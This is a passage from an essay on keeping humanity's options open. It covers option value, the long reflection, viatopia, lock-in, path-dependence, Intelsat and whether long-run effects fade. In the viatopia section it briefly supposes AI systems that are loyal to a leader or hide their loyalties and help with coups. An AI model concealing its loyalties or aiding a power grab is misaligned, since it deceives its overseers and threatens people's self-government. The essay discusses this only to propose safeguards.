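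Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a piece of land that a planner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner learns how much the land would be worth in either condition. Let $B_0$ be the second-period benefit if the land is wild and $B_1$ the benefit if it is developed. The ability to decide later is worth

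$$E[\max(B_0, B_1)] - \max(E[B_0], E[B_1]).$$

The first term is the average result for a planner who learns both values before picking the better use. The second is the average result for a planner who must choose one before learning them. The difference is the option value, and it can't be negative, because a planner who learns nothing useful can still do what they would have done otherwise.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives made-up values for a forest. Preserving it for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something like valuable genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for now and farming the land later is worth 140. If both findings are equally likely, preserving the forest for good is worth 190 on average, but waiting for the finding and then choosing is worth 230. The extra 40 doesn't depend on risk aversion.

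A civilisation might face a similar choice between two permanent paths. Suppose the right path is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth 0, and today nobody can tell which is which. Choosing now is worth 50 on average. If waiting costs 10 but lets people choose correctly 80% of the time, it is worth 70. But while they wait, somebody else might take over and impose a worthless outcome. If the chance of this is $q$, waiting is worth

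$$80(1-q) - 10,$$

which is more than 50 only if $q$ is below 25%.

So waiting is better only under certain conditions. The table shows how much each condition can weaken before waiting loses its advantage, assuming the others stay as they are in the example and nobody takes over.

| Condition | In the example | Waiting stops paying if |
|---|---|---|
| People learn something | They can choose correctly 80% of the time | They can do so 60% of the time or less |
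| They act on what they learn | Always | They do so a third of the time or less, and otherwise guess |
| The choice stays with them | Always | They have a 25% chance or more of losing it |
| Waiting is cheap | It costs 10 | It costs 30 or more |

Smaller problems can add up to the same result. Suppose the people who choose later know the right path 75% of the time, act on what they know 80% of the time, have a 90% chance of keeping the choice, and lose 15 by waiting. Waiting is then worth only 48.

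The example also assumes that nobody can leave a path after taking it. If people could switch once they knew more, they could start down either path today and lose little. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, observes that reversibility is a matter of degree. It also notes that delaying an action often gradually reduces its benefits, and sometimes means missing the only chance to take it.

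Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. The OECD chapter's example is climate policy, where governments could wait for better science before spending money they can't get back, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime. Advanced AI might create the same difficulty, since rivals or competition could determine the future while everyone else is still deciding what to do.

Keeping options open can mean doing more now. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) discusses a firm that has to buy its machines before it knows what its product will sell for, but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price makes the firm buy fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, but the firm may buy more if workers can't. A civilisation might likewise need more wealth or knowledge now to have good choices later.

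There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests which found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. However, in a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, 158 people valued another year of learning at more than 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water. Both results come from small decisions with fairly clear benefits, so we can infer almost nothing from them about how long a civilisation should wait.

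### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill and Ord have proposed a much longer wait. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a description of their idea from the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre. Civilisation would spend perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value before it made an irreversible decision such as whether to spread to the stars. The proposals collected in *What is the "long reflection"?* range in length from centuries to millions of years.

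In Ord's plan, the long reflection comes after humanity has reached safety, and option value shows why this order matters. Suppose, as in the example, that waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the choice is below 25%. The risk per century would then have to stay below about 1 in 350 for a reflection lasting 10,000 years, and below about 1 in 35,000 for one lasting a million years. A civilisation this stable would already have settled much about how it would live. If it became stable through worldwide policing, people might no longer be free to think by the time the reflection started.

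Descriptions of the long reflection also differ on who would do the reflecting. The Institute's allows for people with improved cognitive abilities, but according to *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, proponents want to hold off on transhumanist enhancement, the use of technology to change human nature. Enhancement might help people reason better about what is valuable, but it could also change the values they started with.

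MacAskill now prefers a more general goal, which he calls viatopia in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). Viatopia is a stage at which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do with her life. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia could look like, but he thinks it is unwise to make a long wait part of the goal, because superintelligence might think fast enough to finish the reflection quickly.

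MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians decide what an ideal society would be and aim for it, but past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, often look dystopian to later generations, and he expects ours to look no better. The other approach is to just solve the most urgent problems one by one, as in the philosopher Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering" and the writer Kevin Kelly's similar idea, protopianism. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour, but he thinks superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once. For example, people will have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and they can't work out which matters more from a list of urgent problems.

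MacAskill describes viatopia without describing the destination by borrowing an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who listed goods that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Similarly, a society might need wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk, whatever future its people want. MacAskill's provisional list also includes conditions that would help the society steer, such as a wide variety of possible futures, people willing to reflect on their values, and debates that better arguments tend to win.

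Reducing the risk of extinction and permanent tyranny also keeps the range of possible futures wide, because either would eliminate most other options. But MacAskill's exact definition of viatopia requires neither low risk nor openness. Under that definition, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome is worth 100, a society certain to end up in one fixed future worth 55 qualifies, even though it has no options left. A society with a 60% chance of reaching 100 and a 40% chance of extinction also qualifies.

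*Why viatopia is important*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses another of MacAskill's descriptions of viatopia, "a state of the world where society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". This would at least exclude a society with no options. Still, he treats openness mainly as a means, useful because nobody knows which futures are best. It would become less useful if somebody found out.

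One reader of the Forethought essay suggests that society should stay open forever, because a vision that seems excellent might be a narrow and pitiable end state. Permanent openness would avoid that kind of mistake, but option value alone can't justify it. Keeping an option has no option value if people would never use it, however much they learned. Permanent openness therefore needs a further justification, such as that it is good in itself for each generation to decide how to live.

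In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes keeping options open by preventing autocracy, delaying decisions about space, giving new global institutions an expiry date and slowing the intelligence explosion. He is most concrete about autocracy. AI systems could be loyal to a leader instead of to institutions, or could hide their loyalties, so he suggests requiring them to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Governments could also buy military AI from several providers, so that no single company could compromise all of it.

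He worries that a country or company with a brief technological lead could claim vast resources in space and make its lead permanent. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A treaty could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or limit claims to resources once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. He warns that he hasn't examined these ideas deeply and that many may turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

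Some ways of gaining time would also make it easier for somebody to take the choice away. One plan relies on a single country having a safe lead in AI, so that it can slow down, but MacAskill sees a strong risk that this would create a single extremely powerful actor. He therefore prefers that a leading country divide power internally, or that a coalition of democracies or a global project take the lead. In the waiting example, relying on one country's lead lowers the chance that a rival takes over but raises the chance that the leader does.

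### Disagreement and experiment

People may not learn how to live just by waiting. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assume information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Knowledge about values may be different, because somebody may have to try a new kind of family, economy or mind to find out whether it would be good.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that because people are fallible, they should let others try different ways of living and see how they turn out, just as they should let others defend unpopular opinions. For a related reason, Popper wanted reforms to be small enough that people could see what each one did and correct it if it went wrong.

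Suppose any new way of living has an independent 20% chance of being very good. If the whole world adopts one, the chance of success is 20%. If eight communities each try a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%. But on average only a fifth of the communities do well, so the average outcome is no better than if everyone had adopted the same one. Variety improves the average only if people can tell which communities succeeded and then copy them or move there.

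Several proposals try to make this possible. In the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", many communities pursue their own visions, anyone can leave, and nobody can impose a vision on others. MacAskill's "morally exploratory world" is similar, and he hopes that people's free choices would lead the best societies to win out. This is most plausible when those harmed by a bad experiment can leave. Farm animals can't, and digital minds might not be able to either. Communities might also win because they grow faster or fight better, rather than because people choose them.

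Popper had another argument that supports openness, which Kruus (2025) summarises in *Axiological Cluelessness*. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, but that nobody can predict what people will come to know, because anyone who could state that knowledge now would already have it. He concluded that nobody can forecast the course of history. That conclusion is too strong, since some events don't depend on new knowledge. But the argument does explain how waiting can be worthwhile even if we have no idea what we would learn, just as doctors starting a drug trial have good reason to expect a result without knowing what it will be.

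People also disagree about what is good, and may still disagree once they know all the relevant facts. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes some people who think great futures must be recognisably human in their values, and others who think such futures must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Both groups want to avoid obvious catastrophes from AI. If either group got its way soon after the danger had passed, the argument would end before anyone knew whether the two could agree or compromise.

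Future people may also want things that nobody wants today. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) shows that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful reason to conserve natural assets. The same reasoning applies to ways of life, but people may soon be able to design what their successors want from life. If they do, later preferences will be weaker evidence of whether the original choice was good.

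Leaving people to experiment can be attractive even to someone who thinks that only a narrow range of futures holds most of the value and doesn't expect experimentation to reach it. One participant in the discussion thread accepts that the target is small but compares society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters. Since the Better Futures essays expect most efforts to reach the best future to fail, he would improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better waters. The weakness of this approach is that society could settle into a pleasant state and never leave it, so some people would still have to look for something better.

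### Whether later people would choose well

An open future can include terrible options as well as good ones. In the waiting example, if the outcome that somebody might impose is worth −100 instead of 0, waiting is the better choice only if the chance of that outcome is below about 11%. Supporters of openness can reply that they would try to prevent extinction and permanent tyranny while leaving most other futures possible. This is a good reply for outcomes that nearly everyone considers terrible, but people disagree about many others.

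A more difficult objection comes from people who prioritize preventing suffering. Option value seems to be a reason to want humanity to survive even if we don't know whether the future will be good, since later people could change course if it went badly. The critics doubt that later people would do so, because a future full of suffering is likely to be one in which the people in power don't notice the suffering or don't care about it.

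For example, suppose that if humanity survives, the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, so the average is zero. If people always stopped the bad future in time and got 0 instead, the average would rise to 50. But if the people in charge of the bad future would stop it only 10% of the time, the average would be just 5. Nine-tenths of the option value is lost because the people in charge of a bad future are likely to choose badly.

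Kruus argues that we may really be this ignorant about whether the future will be good. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance when they looked five years ahead, and notes that even population and climate projections rarely go much beyond a century. If we know nothing about the very distant future, he says, then for every utopia there is an equally plausible dystopia, and the expected value of that future is about zero.

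But when the future is large, very little evidence can break this symmetry. In one of Kruus's models, with $10^{18}$ future individuals, a 50.01% chance that the future is good gives it an expected value of $10^{14}$ good lives. If the odds started even, people in the same model could produce the same expected value by stopping one bad future in 2,500 and leaving the good ones alone. So even people who rarely act well could make survival valuable. But they might also ruin one good future in 2,500, which would cancel the gain.

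To say which is more likely, we need some idea of what people will want. Very few people want suffering for its own sake, and those with power can usually protect themselves from it. This is a reason to expect the powerful to correct more mistakes than they make, at least when they are the victims. The reason is much weaker when the victims have no say. Many philosophers argue that people already run farms where most animals have lives worse than no life at all, though hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer. If most future minds are digital and powerless, later decision-makers could be well informed and satisfied with their own lives and still leave a terrible situation unchanged.

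The Better Futures essays don't answer this objection. Moorhouse says in the discussion thread that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring. MacAskill's provisional list for viatopia includes not only openness but also people who are willing to reflect and debates that better arguments tend to win. If those conditions hold, the critics have less to fear. But much of the value then comes from people choosing better, and someone who doubts that they will has little reason to keep the future open for them.

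A reader of the viatopia essay objects to the word "we". He writes that if people could have a productive discussion about where to go, they would have had it already, and that even enlightened people can't agree on anything important. He may be too pessimistic, since countries do sometimes reach agreements on things they care about. But he is right that humanity isn't a single agent choosing from one set of options. A future might be open in that rival governments could each push it in a different direction, while people have no process for comparing those directions and picking one.

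### Who can use the options

Openness can also be dangerous because some options are available to anyone who wants them. One example is Nielsen's recipes for ruin, which a single reckless person could use. Bostrom has argued that technology could make the world vulnerable in this way. Suppose 100 governments can each take some irreversible step, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly thinking it wise. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that at least one wrongly takes the step is about 63%. If a majority has to agree, the chance is practically zero.

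A society can keep more options overall by giving each member fewer. If governments stop individuals from making plagues, those individuals lose an option, but everyone else keeps the options that a plague would have taken from them. The same reasoning applies to a country that could settle most of the galaxy before anyone else had a say. But if such a step required other governments' agreement, a few of them could block it even when it was wise, and whoever enforced the rule might become powerful enough to ignore it.

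The options that matter are those that somebody might have a good reason to use after learning more. In The Technium's *Our Uncertain Uncertainties*, Kelly imagines a decade or more in which progress in AI keeps raising new questions without settling the old ones. He recommends "radical optionality", which means choosing what tends to leave more options later. This is sensible for a person who doesn't know which jobs will exist in ten years, but it is incomplete as a rule for civilisation, because simply counting options gives the wrong advice. A new way to destroy a city would count as a gain, and trivial choices, such as how to arrange furniture, would count for too much.

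### Keeping options without taking bigger gambles

Widening the distribution could also mean deliberately making outcomes more extreme. Option value supports this much less than it may seem to. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, and *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* uses this to explain why uncertain investors put off projects. But an investor who has already bought a factory can no longer gain by waiting to buy it, so she has no reason to make prices more uncertain.

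The case for keeping the range wide depends on whether people can refuse a bad result. Suppose someone faces an even gamble. She might have to accept the result, or she might be able to see it first and take a sure 50 instead.

| Gamble at even odds | Average if she must accept the result | Average if she can take 50 instead |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or 60 | 50 | 55 |
| 0 or 100 | 50 | 75 |
| −100 or 200 | 50 | 125 |

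A gamble with a wider range of outcomes is better for the person taking it only if she can refuse the bad ones. For example, a call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so she gains if the share rises a lot and can let the option lapse if it falls. Fisher notes that the chance to invest later works the same way.

Small experiments can give a civilisation something like this right of refusal. If one city lets AI systems run its courts and the results are bad, it can bring back human judges, and other cities can learn from its mistake. If every country made the change at the same time, no human courts would be left for comparison, and perhaps nobody would have the authority to bring them back.

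## Does path-dependence defeat both aims?

If a city lets AI systems run its courts for thirty years, the old judges will have retired and the law schools may have closed, so going back could be very hard. Such path-dependence is a problem both for people who want to narrow the range of possible futures and for those who want to keep it wide. People who narrow it early have to decide which futures to keep while knowing very little, and may be unable to correct the choice later. Keeping it wide takes more than leaving things alone, because early accidents may then narrow it, and preventing this requires lasting institutions.

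A different objection is that, in the very long run, later events will cancel the effects of almost everything people do now. If that is true, both aims fail, because neither a narrower nor a wider range of futures would last.

### How early accidents become permanent

The mathematician George Pólya studied a process that shows how early luck can have lasting effects. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and keeps doing this forever. Red and black are equally likely on the first draw. But if the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the next ball has a two-thirds chance of being red.

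The share of red balls eventually settles down, but before the first draw it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The variance of the final share is therefore 1/12. After $n$ draws, the variance that remains is on average

$$\frac{1}{12}\times\frac{2}{n+2},$$

so three draws remove 60% of it. The first draw alone removes a third, the same fraction of the variance in the future's value that MacAskill expects this century to settle. The 101st draw removes about 0.02% of the original variance. The early draws matter more only because there are so few balls in the urn.

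Suppose somebody wants more red and can add extra balls. One extra red ball at the start raises the expected final share of red from a half to two-thirds. If they wait until the urn holds 51 balls of each colour, they need 51 extra red balls for the same effect.

Keeping the urn mixed takes a rule as well. For example, someone could add a black ball whenever a red one comes out, and a red ball whenever a black one comes out. Both colours then survive, but the share of red always settles at one half, so the final mixture is predictable.

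In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur used similar models to study technologies with increasing returns, which become more attractive as more people adopt them. Suppose that half of all buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and that they arrive in random order. Each buyer gets a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer or 6 from the other, plus 1 for every earlier buyer who chose the same one. Once either technology is five buyers ahead, every later buyer chooses it, including those who naturally prefer the other. On average, it takes only 25 buyers for one technology to gain that lead.

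Increasing returns can produce stronger feedback than Pólya's urn, where a colour with two-thirds of the balls has a two-thirds chance of being drawn next. If each colour's chance is instead proportional to the *square* of its number of balls, one colour ends up with nearly all the balls. The first draw then removes about 58% of the variance in the outcome, and the first three remove about 81%.

Arthur argued only that the worse technology might win, because early buyers consider what each technology offers them at the time and not how good it would become if everyone used it.

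### What the keyboard dispute shows

The best-known example of a bad path is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout won through an accident of timing. Its designers arranged the letters in the 1870s partly to stop the type bars of early typewriters from jamming. Typists learned the layout, offices bought machines that typists could use, and new typists learned on those machines. The layout outlasted the jamming problem. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that switching to August Dvorak's rival layout would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

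Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy had compared poorly matched groups of typists, and that Dvorak may have been involved in the experiments. They preferred a 1956 study for the US government by Earle Strong, who retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout. The typists needed more than 25 days of practice, four hours a day, to get back to their old speed. With further practice, they improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists. Dvorak's defenders have accused Strong of bias, but the other studies that Liebowitz and Margolis discuss mostly found only a fairly small advantage for Dvorak's layout.

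Everyone in this dispute accepts that QWERTY has lasted partly because of its early lead, but they disagree about how much anyone has lost as a result. If the better layout is only a few per cent faster, a typist who already knows QWERTY may be right to keep using it.

In later work, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished paths that people regret only in hindsight from paths that they could have known at the time were worse than an available alternative. They expect the second kind to be rare, because anyone who sees a much better alternative can usually profit by helping people switch. This is a good reason to think that large, obvious and fixable mistakes don't last long in markets. It is less reassuring about the long-run future, because a mistake discovered only in hindsight could still be terrible, and nobody could profit by offering an alternative under a world government that forbids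 them.

QWERTY alone is also far too little evidence to estimate how often inferior paths persist. Economists study it because its survival seems strange, while cases in which people dropped a bad standard after a few years attract less attention.

### Acting before anyone understands

David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time they understand the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

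In the urn, someone acting at the start needs only one extra ball but may have no idea which colour is better. If they are as likely to choose the wrong colour as the right one, the ball does no good on average. Someone who waits until they are 90% sure may by then need 51 balls. Which time is better depends on whether knowledge grows faster than the effort needed to change course, and AI could speed up both.

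Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to find and cheap to correct. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. His advice favours keeping options open, but it works only if the correctable technology survives competition. People may still adopt a technology that is hard to replace if it is cheaper or more powerful.

### The lock-in paradox

Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, summarises the book as advice to keep possibilities open for later generations. But *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes him as saying that we have to lock in some institutions and ideas "to prevent a more thorough-going lock-in of values", which he calls the lock-in paradox. Otherwise, he expects competition to favour the ideologies that produce the most military power and suppress their rivals. He suggests protecting certain forms of free speech,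 encouraging political experiments, and perhaps stopping any single country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one firm from dominating a market.

A permanent rule can be compatible with keeping options open. A rule against the most aggressive value systems could save more options than it removed, just as a ban on making plagues would.

Enforcing the rule is the harder problem. Hanson objects that any power strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to organise a long reflection, could itself impose a single set of values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than through competition, and complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk.

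Whether Hanson's objection succeeds depends on whether a regulator adds more risk than it removes. Suppose that without a regulator there is a 30% chance that one value system takes over. A regulator reduces this to 5%, but has an independent 20% chance of imposing its own values. The total risk is then 24%, so the regulator helps a little. If its chance of imposing its own values is 30%, the total is about 34%, and the world would be safer without it. A regulator can therefore do nearly everything it was created to do and still leave the future less open. These numbers are made up, and neither writer offers real ones.

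The regulator may not have to be a single central power. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* criticises MacAskill for treating lock-in as determined by technology and ignoring how institutions can sustain many values. It argues that pluralism can survive without permanent war, and calls for more attention to practices that prevent empire. If several powers enforce the rules on one another, none of them needs to be strong enough to rule the rest. That would reduce the danger Hanson describes, but the balance between them would have to last, and it might not in a period of rapid technological change.

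### Agreements with an end date

Another way to reduce the danger is to make the rules temporary. In his proposals for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should end after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. If AI squeezes decades of change into a few years, 20 years could be far too long, so MacAskill adds that a law could instead end after computers have done a certain amount of computation. He thinks temporary rules especially suit questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have.

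His example of success is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. The United States began with about 60% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent arrangement later, although its negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

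It kept the promise. Negotiations began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself.

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | About 60% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
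| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

So a dominant country did give up much of its control. But Intelsat's case doesn't show what happens when an agreement runs out, because its members had a duty to renegotiate and the interim arrangements continued until new ones replaced them. A fixed end date would have given the weaker members more power to insist on change, but it might have left the network without rules if the talks had failed.

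Some early decisions also outlasted the interim period. The interim agreements required their replacement to follow the same principles, including the commitment to a single global system. The United States also used its early influence to get geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, instead of the medium-altitude satellites that AT&T had planned. Forethought explains that the American government was willing to give up influence later because it expected the most important decisions to come early. A temporary agreement can therefore have some permanent effects.

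The main reason for caution is that everyone expected America's technological lead to shrink. The Europeans could accept poor terms for a few years because they expected to negotiate from a stronger position later. A country that is ahead in AGI might instead become more dominant each year, and Forethought admits that such a country would have less reason to accept this bargain. Forethought also leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' promises if one of them gained a decisive advantage.

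Outside competition eventually did more to change Intelsat than its founding agreements had. Regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001. An AGI project might face no such competition. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends avoiding permanent decisions where possible, but also proposes giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* warns that the first AGI project might turn into a world government, and partly for that reason recommends that the project's arrangements be interim and time-limited. But if the project did become a world government, nobody outside it could make its leaders step down when the time limit expired.

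End dates can also remove protections. Suppose a ban on seizing resources in space comes up for renewal every 20 years and has a 90% chance of passing each time. It has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals, and the countries best placed to seize the resources have the most reason to vote against it. End dates don't completely avoid the lock-in paradox either, because a rule that all laws must expire works only if that rule stays in force.

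### Will anything last?

Most things people do seem to have little effect after a few generations, whereas the worry so far has been that early choices last too long. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* cites economists who have looked for lasting effects of major historical events and often failed to find them. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, they found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas that suffered most and least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

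Researchers have also reported effects that lasted for centuries. The plough may have increased the division of labour between men and women, and the slave trade may have reduced trust in the African regions it hit hardest. Thorstad replies that there are few such findings, that many are controversial, and that most of the events had equally important effects at the time. This is fair evidence that large shocks often fade, but a bombed city's recovery may depend on something that lasted, such as a good harbour or people's wish to return home. Also, none of these events happened in a world where AI systems could enforce a constitution.

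Even a lasting effect may be impossible to judge in advance. In Thorstad's example, a careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government or her chief opponent. If the two are equally likely, the enormous possible effects cancel out in expectation. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but Thorstad thinks it is very difficult even now to say whether for better or worse.

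*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* models the worry about fading effects. Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on preventing existential catastrophe would add a small amount $p$ to the chance that a civilisation still exists a thousand years from now. After that, a catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the money had helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, aliens or a newly evolved species might build a civilisation in its place. Either event would cancel the difference the money had made. If such events happen at an average rate of $r$ per year, the chance that none has happened after $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$.

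If civilisation stays on Earth and produces value $v$ each year until time $T$, when Earth becomes uninhabitable, the grant is worth

$$p\,v\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{p\,v}{r}\left(1-e^{-rT}\right).$$

Tarsney deliberately chooses numbers unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that all of humanity, working on survival for a thousand years, could raise the chance of surviving by one percentage point, and that the grant buys a proportional share of this work. That makes $p$ about 2 in 100 trillion. With $v$ at 6 billion healthy years of life per year, the grant adds an average of 0.00012 healthy years for each year its effect lasts. To match the health programmes, the effect has to last about 83 million years on average, which requires $r$ to be below 0.000000012.

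The threshold is much easier to meet if civilisation spreads through space. Tarsney assumes that it expands at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star supports 300 million people. The number of stars it has reached then grows roughly with the cube of time, and $r$ only has to be below about 0.000135, which means that an effect lasting 7,400 years on average is enough. The table gives the value of the grant as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

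| Cancelling events per year | Average time until one happens | Value if civilisation stays on Earth | Value if it settles space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

Because the values in the last column are so large, even a small chance of them can make the grant the better option. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that cancelling events happen only once in a million years. These possibilities alone make the grant worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes. Tarsney therefore concludes that the case for longtermism survives if we maximise expected value. But he is uneasy about relying on such tiny probabilities of enormous benefits,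 and his results show how heavily the case may depend on them.

Extinction is also a favourable example. An action makes a lasting difference only if both the state it brings about and the state that would have existed without it last. A country that abolishes a cruel law gains little in the long run if the next government restores it, or if the country would have abolished it ten years later anyway. Tarsney expects that reforms of institutions and values can be undone, or achieved later, more easily than survival can. That weakens the case for trying to narrow the future by spreading good values, or to keep it open with a good constitution.

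### MacAskill's reply

In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill answers that people can't apply this objection only to the projects they dislike. Someone who wants to prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the very long run must think that a civilisation run by humans would be better than one run by AI systems. If they can make that judgement, it is hard to see why they could never judge between two futures run by different groups of humans. The value of preventing extinction also depends partly on what would replace us. If another species or aliens would often build a civilisation about as good as ours in our place, preventing our extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems.

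His other reply is that the rate of disruption may change. Tarsney's model keeps the rate $r$ constant, partly for simplicity and partly to make longtermism harder to defend. If AI lets some group secure its position or its values, as MacAskill expects, $r$ could fall sharply. Suppose an institution has a 1% chance of collapsing each year until the world stabilizes, and no chance afterwards. Its chance of lasting indefinitely is about 61% if the world stabilizes in 50 years, but less than 1% if that takes 500 years.

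MacAskill even thinks the founders of the United States may turn out to have had such a lasting effect. Their liberal values have survived in a recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the United States wins a race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the values might last an extremely long time. The founders would then have got roughly what they wanted without foreseeing AI. This suggests that lasting influence doesn't always require detailed forecasts, but it is only one hopeful case, and many other constitutions have failed.

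His reply convincingly rebuts the claim that nothing people do can last, but it doesn't show that $r$ will fall. It also implies that poor early choices are more dangerous, because the developments that would preserve a good decision would preserve a bad one just as well.

### Room for either aim

An early choice's effect on a given feature of the future can't both fade away and last forever. Suppose that before each draw from Pólya's urn there is a 1% chance that someone empties it and starts again with one ball of each colour. After 500 draws, there is less than a 1% chance that the first ball still makes any difference. If nobody ever empties the urn, the first ball matters forever. Some features of the future may be like the urn that gets emptied, and others like the urn that doesn't. Which company leads in AI this year may soon stop mattering, while human extinction would probably be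 permanent whatever happened next.

Narrowing makes sense for features that will last and that people already understand well enough to judge. Preventing extinction or permanent tyranny is the best candidate, since later generations are unlikely to wish that we had allowed either. The case for narrowing is much weaker for detailed questions about values. If people have a 55% chance of pushing a lasting feature in the right direction and a 45% chance of making it equally worse, the expected gain is only a tenth of what it would be if they were certain to get it right, and at 50% it is zero.

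Keeping the future open requires less permanence than the lock-in paradox suggests. The safeguards only have to last until people have learned enough to choose, and new ones can replace them along the way. But in the meantime, no group can be allowed to become strong enough to ignore the rules. Intelsat's members met this condition because American dominance was shrinking and the other countries expected to gain bargaining power. A safeguard with a 1% chance of failing each year would probably survive fifty years of learning, though not a long reflection.

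## What does steering the future cost?

A safeguard can last fifty years only if somebody enforces it, whether it protects variety or rules out terrible futures. Both aims therefore require steering, which means deliberately acting to make some long-run futures more likely than others. Steering has downsides even when the aim is good. The enforcers may abuse their power or forbid the wrong things. People may die waiting for benefits that AI could have brought sooner, and a country that holds back may lose to one that doesn't.

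### The power to rule out futures

The best-known argument for accepting such power is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If governments in the imagined world had banned nuclear physics, the unemployed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly.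 If governments had confiscated glass and batteries, some people would have hidden theirs. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and the police execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials.

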